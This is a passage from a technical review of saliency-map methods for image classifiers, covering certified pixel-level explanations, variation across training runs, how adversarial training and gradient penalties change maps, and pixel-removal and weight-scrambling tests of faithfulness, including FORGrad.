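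They also tested the maps against worst-case changes to CIFAR-10 images, using a slightly relaxed version of the method. This version was significantly more stable than SmoothGrad but only about as stable as averaging squared gradients. Training a network to resist misclassification hardly helped. Under attack on MNIST, its maps kept 58.5% of their top pixels, compared with 57.3% for a normally trained network.

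### Certifying one pixel at a time

Unlike an overlap guarantee, the per-pixel certificates in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) show which pixels a user can rely on. The method computes the map for 100 noisy copies of the image and records whether each pixel is in the top $K\%$. It certifies a pixel as important if it can establish that the pixel is in the top $K\%$ with probability above $\tau$, and as unimportant if it can establish that the pixel is outside with probability above $\tau$. Otherwise, it leaves the pixel undecided.

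Their main setting is $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.674$, the radius is $0.15 \times 0.674$, or about 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, each value can change by

$$\frac{0.101}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \times 255 \approx 0.07 \text{ grey levels}$$

An ordinary image file can't store a change that small. The certified radius would also allow about 665 of the values to change by one whole grey level each. Ghorbani and colleagues added random noise of 8 grey levels, which has a total length of about 12, or 120 times the certified radius. The guarantees therefore don't cover the changes that first showed how unstable maps can be.

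Under the certificate, an important pixel cannot become unimportant within the radius, but a new certified map could still show it as undecided. For example, a pixel that is in the top group for 76% of noisy copies could drop to 52%, which is still a majority but below the 75% threshold.

A larger $\tau$ would give a larger radius but require more copies. At $\tau = 0.95$, Anani and colleagues could certify almost nothing. Even agreement among all 100 copies would not be enough, because it would happen 0.6% of the time for a pixel whose true probability is only 0.95, and they allow an error rate of 0.1%.

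### Which maps can be certified

Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets, a VGG network and a vision transformer. They used 100 images that the classifiers recognised with high confidence. Layer-wise relevance propagation and CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, were not available for the transformer.

For maps computed at the input pixels, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels and layer-wise relevance propagation came second. Nearly all pixels were undecided for the raw gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. RISE did much better than perturbation methods did in the worst-case searches by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. However, those searches did not include RISE, and they tested ordinary maps, whereas the certificates apply to majority votes over noisy copies of the image.

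The RISE maps are very coarse because Anani and colleagues built the masks from grids of 6 by 6 cells, each about 37 pixels wide. Layer-wise relevance propagation did well without such coarse masks, and could mark a detail as small as a fish's eye. The variant they tested passes relevance through the convolutional layers only along positive weights. The variant that reduces to gradient times input would presumably have done as badly as that method did.

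Coarse maps were not always stable. Occlusion, with a 16-pixel square and a step of 8 pixels, had few certified pixels at the input. Anani and colleagues attribute RISE's advantage to random masking. But RISE's cells are also more than twice as wide as the occlusion square, and each mask hides about 90% of the image, which may also make its scores more stable. Separating these explanations would require comparing random and fixed masks of the same size.

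The methods generally had more certified pixels when Anani and colleagues applied them to the network's last spatial layer and enlarged the result. In ResNet-18, that layer is a 7 by 7 grid, so each score covers 32 by 32 pixels. The transformer's grid is 14 by 14. With this model, the Grad-CAM family did poorly, while RISE remained stable.

The share of certified pixels can be misleading if $K$ is small. Suppose a method ranks the pixels at random for every copy. With $K = 5\%$, each pixel is outside the top group in 95% of copies, so with enough copies every pixel is certified as unimportant. With $K = 50\%$, no pixel would be certified as either important or unimportant.

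Anani and colleagues therefore tested whether the certified pixels were in the right place. They combined four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid, made a map for one of the classes, and counted how many of the pixels certified as important lay in the correct quarter. At the input, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation offered the best balance of stability and localisation, and deleting the pixels certified as important in their maps reduced confidence the most. At the last layer of the convolutional networks, the raw gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest shares of certified pixels, but they located the right image no better than chance. Their maps were stable because they showed almost the same grid pattern for every input.

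## Retraining experiments: how training changes the maps

In a retraining experiment, researchers compare the maps that differently trained classifiers produce for the same image. A perturbation test instead changes the image and keeps the classifier fixed. In some retraining experiments, the classifiers differ only because of randomness in training. In others, researchers deliberately change the training to get cleaner maps.

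### Same data, different random start

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random batches. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and varied only these random choices. The copies had similar accuracy, 87.4 to 89.1% on held-out images, but their raw gradient maps differed considerably. In hand-picked examples, such as a photograph of a golf ball, the highlighted areas hardly overlapped.

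To measure the variation over all images, they computed the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each pixel's score across the networks, and took the ratio

$$\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

If pixels 1 and 2 were always equal, training could by chance produce either of the two four-pixel classifiers from the first section, $x_1 + x_3$ or $x_2 + x_3$. Their maps are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). If each occurs half the time, the mean is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the standard deviation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the ratio is 1.7.

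For the raw gradient maps of ResNet18, the ratio was 0.59, so the variation was 70% larger than the pattern the networks shared. At that ratio, the maps of two networks typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.26, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated ones. The table shows the ratios on Imagenette. SHAP credits each pixel with its average contribution to the output across many combinations of pixels.

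| Map | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

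Even 30 unrelated maps would give a ratio of about 0.18, because averaging them doesn't cancel them out completely, and SHAP's ratio isn't far above that.

Grad-CAM does best, but the ratio is biased in its favour because Grad-CAM drops negative values, and scores that can't be negative can't cancel out. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.7 despite containing no information, while random scores between −1 and 1 would have a true ratio of zero. With top-layer Grad-CAM, the two ResNets exceed 1.7 but VGG19 doesn't. Woerl and colleagues also compared the methods by structural similarity on four images and found roughly the same ranking, except that LIME was lower.

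Averaging over noisy copies of the image made little difference on Imagenette, although Ye and Farnia found that it increased the overlap between networks' top pixels. On CIFAR-10 it helped somewhat, raising the ratio for ResNet101 from 0.744 to 0.878. Woerl and colleagues used only 50 images for the averaged maps, so small differences in that row mean little.

The initial weights explain only part of the variation. When Woerl and colleagues gave all the networks the same initial weights, the ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. They also trained 20 networks for each of many small architectures on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing. Maps were more consistent in wider networks and less consistent in deeper ones. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling made the maps much less consistent.

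Kinks in the activation function don't seem to cause this variation. The VGG19 networks in the table use the smooth softplus instead of ReLU, and their maps vary about as much as those of the other networks. A smooth activation can keep one network's map steady when the image changes slightly, but it doesn't make two training runs produce the same function.

### Averaging over trained networks

Woerl and colleagues' remedy is to average the maps of many networks. If the networks' deviations from the shared pattern are independent, averaging $n$ networks multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 5.5 for 30 networks and 7 for 50. The drawback is having to train 30 or 50 networks instead of one, a procedure Ye and Farnia call computationally intensive. Even three networks would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 1.

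The average of several networks' raw gradient maps is the raw gradient map of an ensemble that averages their class scores, by the same reasoning as for SmoothGrad. The averaged map is faithful to that ensemble but not necessarily to any network in it. In the four-pixel example, the average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), although neither classifier gives any pixel a weight of 0.5.

Woerl and colleagues accept this because they want to learn about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample predict how a patient will respond to treatment. They treat a single network as a tool and its quirks as noise. They add that the variation means some maps are incomplete, but it doesn't make any of them wrong. Averaging also does not remove errors that all the networks share, such as those due to their architecture.

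### Noise and gradient penalties in training

Smilkov and colleagues added random noise to the training images of two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for ImageNet. In visual comparisons, which are the only evidence here, the maps became sharper, and they looked most coherent when SmoothGrad also averaged them over noisy copies of the input image.

A linear model with squared loss shows why noise in training might have this effect. Let $w$ be the weights, $y$ the target and $z$ noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel. The average loss over the noise is

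$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w \cdot (x + z) - y)^2\right] = (w \cdot x - y)^2 + \sigma^2 \|w\|^2$$

Training a linear model with noise penalises large weights. Those weights are the model's raw gradient map, so the training also penalises large gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) cites earlier work that extends this link to nonlinear models in the limit of infinitely many noise samples.

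Such a penalty can also remove some of the variation between training runs. In the four-pixel example, any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ give the same outputs on the training images. The maps (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) both have a squared length of 2, while (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) has the lowest possible, 1.5. With a light penalty, every run would end up very close to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This map is smoother than the other two, with a total variation of 1.5 instead of 3 or 2. It is also accurate for the new classifier, which uses both of the first two pixels, but it would be wrong for either original classifier. Runs of a deep network can still reach different solutions, because its training has no single optimum.

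Smilkov and colleagues suggested two more direct penalties for future work, one on the size of the derivatives and one on large differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels. The second would favour smooth maps, but it would also hinder a classifier whose task depends on isolated pixels.

### Why adversarial training makes maps sparse

In adversarial training, the program searches for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, and then trains on the changed image. The usual limit is that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. For a linear score $w \cdot x$, the worst change moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight and lowers the score by

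$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Training against such changes discourages a large sum of absolute weights, which tends to push small weights to zero. The resulting map is sparse, with a few pixels holding most of the score. According to Bhusal and colleagues, Chalasani and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in neural networks. Unlike the squared penalty, the absolute-weight penalty is the same for all three four-pixel maps, because each map's absolute weights add up to 2.

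*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which the sparser classifier is less accurate. The label is +1 or −1. One feature matches it 95% of the time, and many others are almost pure noise, with means shifted slightly towards the label. If there are 10,000 of these noisy features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of 0.03, their average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, so a standard classifier relies on them. But an adversary can reverse the shift by moving each one 0.06 in the opposite direction, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature stays 95% accurate under the same attack, and adversarial training selects it.

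The standard classifier's map has 10,000 equally faint scores, while the robust classifier's map has a single bright one. Each map is correct for its own classifier. If real images contain many such weak cues, the faint scatter in an ordinary map marks cues the classifier uses, and adversarial training removes the scatter by making the classifier stop using them.

Tsipras and colleagues found that a standard linear classifier for handwritten digits gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label, whereas a robust one ignored pixels below a certain level of correlation.

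### Why the maps resemble objects

Sparsity alone doesn't explain why the maps of adversarially trained networks look like the objects in the images. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network that learns to ignore them will rely on features more like those people use. They support this with pictures of the networks' gradients, which they judge to be much closer to human perception than those of standard networks.

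Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, give a geometric explanation. For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias term, the smallest change that flips the prediction has length

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\| \, |\cos \delta|$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the map. This length is greatest when the map is proportional to the image, so the classifier is hardest to fool on images that its map resembles. A similar identity holds for ReLU networks without bias terms, if the distance comes from a linear approximation and the map shows the difference between two class scores. Bias terms loosen the relation.

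Etmann and colleagues made networks more robust with a gradient penalty instead of adversarial training. They fine-tuned ResNet50 on ImageNet with seven penalty strengths and trained 16 networks on handwritten digits. In both cases, the more robust networks typically produced maps that were more aligned with the image, though the effect levelled off for digits. This pattern held on average but not for every image. The experiments suggest that a network can produce such maps without training on adversarial examples, as long as it becomes robust in some other way.

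A map can align with the image without showing what the classifier uses. Etmann and colleagues note that alignment depends on how the software encodes pixels. As with gradient times input, scores on black pixels stored as zero add nothing to the alignment, even if the classifier relies on those pixels.

Srinivas and colleagues focus on how real images vary. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays. If this part forms a surface, or manifold, any small change to an image has one component along the surface and one that leads off it. For faint random noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the output changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, with an average square of $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2$. The off-surface noise contributes $\sigma^2 \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$, where $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$ is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The off-surface share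 of the classifier's response is therefore

$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

This is also the share of the map that lies off the surface. If a classifier doesn't respond to changes that never occur in real images, its map contains only changes that do occur.

In the four-pixel example, pixels 1 and 2 are always equal, so (1, −1, 0, 0) points off the surface. A quarter of the squared length of (1, 0, 1, 0) lies in that direction, while (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) has no component in it. A gradient penalty removes the off-surface part first because removing it doesn't change the model's output on real images. Reducing the remaining part of the gradient makes it harder for the model to tell the classes apart.

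Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, training for use with noisy images, and adversarial training. As they strengthened each method, the networks first became less sensitive to off-surface changes, while their response to changes along the surface hardly changed. Beyond some point that response fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The maps looked most natural at intermediate strengths. They judged naturalness by comparing each gradient with the direction in which an image-generating model would change the image to make it more typical, using a similarity measure that matches human perception well. This measures how natural a map looks, but not whether it is faithful.

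### Where the accounts differ

When a network's map becomes cleaner, the network loses useful evidence in the example by Tsipras and colleagues, but in the account by Srinivas and colleagues it at first loses only its response to changes that never occur in real images. The two are compatible, because the weak features in the first example vary independently, so no direction there leads off the surface on which the data lie. Accuracy can roughly distinguish the cases. If it stays the same, the network may have lost only off-surface sensitivity, but a large drop suggests that it has lost useful evidence.

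The geometric account by Etmann and colleagues explains why a map would resemble the whole image, including the background, while Srinivas and colleagues expect the best classifier's map to leave out parts that don't help distinguish the classes. When Srinivas and colleagues added a meaningless letter "A" to images of digits, an ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the "A" than on the digit, and the gap was much larger for an adversarially trained network. They don't expect such a clean separation for many-class datasets, where the background can be evidence for the class.

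### Adding a filter to the network

Bhusal and colleagues compared natural training on ordinary images, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra filter after the network's first block of layers. The filter smooths each feature map with a fixed Gaussian over a 3-by-3 window, mixes the smoothed maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. This preserves fine detail, so the filter can only strengthen coarser patterns relative to it.

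The experiments used a small network for Fashion-MNIST and ResNets for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The map measures are averages over 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 if a single pixel has the entire score. Lower relative output stability means a more stable map.

| Dataset | Measure | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
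|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Accuracy under attack | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
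| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Accuracy under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

The sparsity and stability values in the table are for raw gradient maps. Adversarial training made these maps sparser on all three datasets, but only slightly on Imagenette. It also did little to make the Imagenette network robust. The network still misclassified nearly 88% of the attacked images, even though the attack could change each pixel value by only one grey level, and its ordinary accuracy fell by more than 25 points.

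A sparser map isn't necessarily smoother. The Gini index doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both have a Gini index of 0.5, although their total variations are 3 and 1. Bhusal and colleagues did not measure spatial smoothness.

Input stability was measured as the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps before and after adding random noise that left the prediction unchanged. Adversarial training raised SSIM on every dataset, and the filter raised it further, most clearly on Imagenette and at moderate to high noise.

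The slightly worse relative output stability after adversarial training does not necessarily mean that the maps changed more, because the measure divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. If training reduces the change in the map by 20% and the change in the scores by 30%, the measure gets about 14% worse even though the map changes less.

The filter recovered most of that loss on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette. On CIFAR-10 it improved the value only from 2.55 to 2.54, still well above the 2.33 of natural training. Placing the filter after the second or third block instead gave 2.56 and 2.57, slightly worse than using no filter.

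Bhusal and colleagues report inconsistent CIFAR-10 results for Integrated Gradients. They give the filtered network's relative output stability as 4.36 in their main comparison and 4.16 in a later comparison of filters. Natural training scored 4.25, so whether the filtered network does better depends on which value is used. The two Imagenette values also differ, but by less (5.57 and 5.59).

The comparison of filters also gives a rough idea of how much these values vary by chance. By the formula in the paper, the Gaussian filter has a standard deviation of about 5 pixels on a grid 32 pixels wide. This is so much wider than its 3-by-3 window that all nine weights are within 3% of one ninth, which makes the filter almost the same as the plain mean filter in the same comparison. Yet for raw gradient maps on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian filter scored 2.54 and the mean filter 2.59, compared with 2.55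 without a filter. On Imagenette, the two filters scored 2.77 and 2.52. These gaps probably reflect randomness in training or in the measurement, and the Gaussian filter's improvement of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 is much too small to count as evidence that it helps.

These experiments cover only convolutional networks. Bhusal and colleagues suggest testing transformers and larger datasets next, and warn that adversarial training can behave differently at scale.

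### A cleaner map of a different classifier

A retrained network is a different classifier, so its map can't explain what the original did. On Imagenette, the filtered network classified 66.6% of images correctly and the naturally trained one 96.3%, so the original was right and the replacement wrong on at least 29.7% of the images. Even where both are right, they may rely on different pixels, as $x_1 + x_3$ and $x_2 + x_3$ do. If the scatter in the original map came from weak but useful cues, the new map is cleaner because the new network no longer uses them. The 65 people who rated the maps for Bhusal and colleagues were therefore comparing maps of three different classifiers.

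This objection matters most to an investigator who wants to know why a system already in use made a mistake. A developer who hasn't yet chosen a system can avoid it by deploying the classifier with the clearer maps, because the maps then describe the classifier that makes the decisions. That classifier is also harder to fool, but it is less accurate on ordinary images, by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 30 on Imagenette in these experiments.

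SmoothGrad allows a similar choice without retraining. Its expected map is the exact gradient of a blurred class score. A developer can deploy the blurred classifier by averaging the scores of many noisy copies of the image at every prediction. The map then explains the deployed classifier, but each prediction takes many passes through the network, and accuracy may drop if the network wasn't trained on noisy images.

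For researchers who want to learn about the world, the loss of accuracy matters more than the change of classifier. If a standard network classifies 90.9% of images correctly and a robust one only 80.5%, the images contain evidence about their classes that the robust network doesn't use, and its map can't show that evidence.

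## Pixel-removal tests: whether smoother maps stay faithful

Retraining can produce cleaner maps by changing the classifier. For a fixed classifier, the usual measure of faithfulness is a pixel-removal test. If a map is right about which pixels matter, deleting the highest-scoring ones should damage the prediction more than deleting others. The test gives a single score, which depends heavily on how the pixels are deleted.

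### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces an image's pixels with a fill value such as black, starting with those that have the highest attribution scores, and plots the classifier's output against the share of pixels replaced. A smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area and call the result faithfulness.

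The classifier $f_2$, which outputs the larger of two pair averages, shows how this works. Its image is (0.50, 0.50, 0.49, 0.49) and its raw gradient map is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so the deletion order is 1, 2, 3, 4. With black as the fill, the output goes from 0.50 to 0.49, 0.49, 0.245 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of

$$0.25 \times \left(\frac{0.50 + 0}{2} + 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.245\right) = 0.369$$

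Now compare a scattered order that alternates between the pairs.

| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.369 | 0.375 | 0.006 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.309 | 0.313 | 0.004 |

The scattered order scores better on deletion because it damages both pairs early, while the compact order leaves the second pair intact to support the output. The compact order scores better on insertion because one complete pair raises the output more than half of each pair does.

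Real networks show a similar pattern. Muzellec and colleagues made random maps unrelated to the classifier. Some had a single soft blob in a random place, and others had the same values scattered over the image. The scattered maps had a deletion area of 0.138, almost as good as the raw gradient's 0.127, while the blobs had 0.205. On insertion, both kinds were far behind the raw gradient (0.179 and 0.187, against 0.316). Deleting isolated pixels evidently harms a network's predictions even when they are chosen at random.

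Both curves use only the order of the scores, so a map with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result as one with 0.51 and 0.49. This limitation matters for one of the methods below.

### Damaged images, retraining and imputation

Replacing pixels with black dots produces an image unlike those in the training data. If the class score falls, the removed pixels may have been evidence for the class, or the dots themselves may have disrupted the prediction. A curve of score against pixels removed can't distinguish between these explanations.

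Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, answered this objection with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They replaced the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the damaged images, and measured its accuracy. Because the training images were damaged in the same way as the test images, the new network was no longer being tested on an unfamiliar kind of image.

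With 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph removed at random, a ResNet-50 retrained on such images still classified about 64% of them correctly, compared with about 77% for intact images. Without retraining, accuracy was close to zero. Most of the accuracy lost at that level in a removal test without retraining therefore comes from the images being unlike those the model was trained on, rather than from lost evidence.

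But the retrained network is a new classifier. Suppose that pixels 1 and 2 are always equal and the original classifier is $x_1 + x_3$. Deleting pixel 1 removes one of the two pixels it uses. A retrained network would use pixel 2 instead and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would assign pixel 1 no importance. ROAR measures whether the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks, which depends on the data as much as on the classifier.

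The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map covers a bird exactly, removing its top pixels leaves a bird-shaped patch of flat colour, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the outline. Accuracy then stays high, so the map scores poorly even though it marked the right pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leakage strongly affects the results of removal tests.

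Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Where the neighbours are missing too, it finds all the missing values together by solving a system of linear equations. The holes become hard to spot, which reduces both the leakage and the strangeness of the images. Different versions of the test then give more similar rankings of the methods. ROAD also tests the original classifier without retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

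Imputed images still do not look natural, because a large filled region looks like a smooth smear. Imputation also has its own bias. For $f_1 = x_1 + x_3$ and an image with 0.5 in all four pixels, removing pixels 1 and 3 and filling them from their neighbours restores exactly 0.5 in both. The output stays at 1.0, even though these are the only pixels $f_1$ uses. Isolated pixels are easier to restore from their surroundings than large regions are. Filling from neighbours therefore tends to favour compact maps on deletion, whereas filling with black tends to favour scattered ones.

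### What ROAR found for averaged maps

Hooker and colleagues compared the methods with a random order of pixels on three collections of photographs. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random, and neither did the raw gradient, as in the smaller retraining test by Kim and colleagues.

SmoothGrad did no better than the individual maps it averages and required many times as much computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which use the squares and the variance of the same derivatives, respectively, clearly did better than removing pixels in random order.

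Noise reduction alone can't easily explain the difference between SmoothGrad and its squared version, because both average over the same noisy copies of the image. But squaring stops opposite signs from cancelling, so the squared version keeps pixels that the classifier responds to in every copy, even if the direction of the response depends on the rest of the image. Finding such pixels improves a map's score on a removal test.

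### Scrambling the weights

A removal test can show that a map is poor, but a map can also look convincing while depending little on the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer down towards the pixels, and making a new map after each layer. Replacing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. In a second check, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

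The maps from the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed when the classifier's weights were scrambled. Those from Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed until the scrambling reached the lowest layers. These two methods produce some of the sharpest and most attractive outlines of the object, but Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no classifier, gives similar pictures. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the image, so the object's outline remained visible after scrambling when the maps showed absolute values. With signed scores, however, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after scrambling fell to about zero.

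Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the results of sanity checks depend on the choice of task. If an image is empty except for one object, almost any map will highlight that object, whether the network is trained or random. Using specially designed tasks, they showed that some of the original conclusions may reflect the tasks more than the methods.

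Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. When the upper layers are randomized, the lower ones still produce the same activations. A feature with a large activation will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its pattern, but the checks penalise this similarity. The checks also favour noise. A method that outputs new random dots each time would pass perfectly because its maps would have almost nothing in common. Binder and colleagues conclude that the checks are unsuitable for ranking methods.

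The checks are therefore useful for catching one kind of failure. If a map stays the same when nearly the whole network is random, it can't depend much on what the network has learned. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad pass, but this is weak evidence that they are faithful, because a map that is merely noisy can pass too.

### FORGrad: filtering out fine detail

FORGrad, the filter by Muzellec and colleagues, smooths across neighbouring pixels, unlike SmoothGrad. They developed it from a comparison of fine detail in different kinds of maps.

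A Fourier transform describes a map as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the image once to fine ones that change at every pixel. Muzellec and colleagues averaged the strength of the waves over 1,000 images, combined all directions, and fitted a straight line to strength against fineness. A steep downward slope means the map has little fine detail. Gradient-based maps, which contain the grid left by downsampling, had flatter slopes than maps from occlusion and random masking and generally scored lower on faithfulness.

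FORGrad removes the fine detail in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and its Fourier transform.
2. Set every wave finer than a cut-off $\sigma^*$ to zero.
3. Transform the result back into an array of pixels.
4. Use this filtered gradient in the attribution method in place of the original.

The cut-off is the value that gives the highest average faithfulness on a set of tuning images:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_\sigma \; \text{average of } \left(\text{insertion area} - \text{deletion area}\right)$$

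The best cut-off frequency differs between networks and attribution methods. In one example with gradient times input, it was 10 cycles per image, which removes waves shorter than about 22 pixels from an image 224 pixels wide.

The table gives faithfulness on ResNet50 with the usual fill value of zero and with random noise. The noise values are recalculated as the published insertion area minus the published deletion area, because two of the printed differences don't match their components.

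| Map | Zero fill | Zero fill, filtered | Noise fill | Noise fill, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 0.41 | – | 0.34 | – |

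When removed pixels were replaced with zero, filtering greatly helped the weaker methods and brought SmoothGrad close to RISE, which took 13 times as long to compute. It did not help SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. On a vision transformer, filtering raised the raw gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10, but raised SmoothGrad's from 0.11 to 0.17. On ConvNeXt, it lowered the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.07.

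When a different fill replaces the constant one, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad lose more than half of their score and drop from a clear lead to slightly behind SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's gain from filtering also shrinks, from 0.14 to 0.03.

With the noise fill, the gains also come entirely from insertion, except for the small gain of Integrated Gradients. For the raw gradient, filtering raised the insertion area from 0.27 to 0.37 but made deletion slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. Five of the seven filtered methods did slightly worse on deletion. One would expect this if compact regions help a network recognise a partly restored image, as a complete pair does for $f_2$. The filtered map may find the important regions better, or any map might gain from having its high scores close together. The random blobs had an insertion area of only 0.187, which suggests that compactness alone isn't enough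 and that a blurred map must also have its blobs in roughly the right places.

FORGrad did not change which methods passed the weight-scrambling check and which failed.

### Tuning on the score used for evaluation

Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off by faithfulness and then reported faithfulness as the main result, but they tuned on 1,280 images and tested on another 1,280. Fitting one number to 1,280 images leaves little room for overfitting, so the gains on the test images are probably real on this measure.

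The weakness is that the filter is tuned on the same measure used to evaluate it. If no filter helps, the procedure leaves the gradient unchanged, so the score on the tuning images cannot fall. The unfiltered methods had no comparable setting to adjust. A higher score shows that some amount of blurring improves results on the test, but those results also depend on factors unrelated to the classifier.

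Measures that were not used in the tuning are more informative, and their results were mixed. μFidelity, which removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in output with the sum of their scores, hardly changed, and the cut-off that gave its best value often differed from the one chosen in tuning. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias of μFidelity towards fine detail, since random scattered maps score 0.31 and random blobs 0.14. The maps became more stable under random noise for most methods, most clearly for the raw gradient, but not for Integrated Gradients.

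Muzellec and colleagues also tried filtering the finished map instead of the gradient. For the raw gradient, both approaches gave 0.28. For SmoothGrad, filtering the map gave 0.32, compared with 0.23 for no filter and 0.37 for filtering the gradient. Blurring the finished map by the right amount therefore achieves a large part of the improvement.

They also point out that these tests favor RISE and occlusion, which also score pixels by hiding parts of the image. A gradient comes from a network trained to classify and doesn't match the tests in this way.

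### Guided Integrated Gradients and IDGI

Other researchers have tried to remove noise from Integrated Gradients by changing the path or the way each step counts. Myana and colleagues describe these methods with a common formula. Divide the path from the baseline to the image into steps, and let $\delta f_k$ be the change in output at step $k$. Each step's change goes to the pixels according to weights $w_i$ that depend on the gradient at that point:

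$$\phi_i = \sum_k w_i(g_k) \, \delta f_k$$

Integrated Gradients roughly corresponds to weights in proportion to the gradient $g_i$.

Guided Integrated Gradients changes the path by moving the pixels with the smallest gradients first, choosing them again at every step, instead of brightening all pixels together. This keeps the path away from places where the gradient is very large and often erratic. Myana and colleagues object that large gradients can also carry information, so the path avoids useful gradients as well as erratic ones. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps can't run in parallel and each takes about 20 times as long as in Integrated Gradients.

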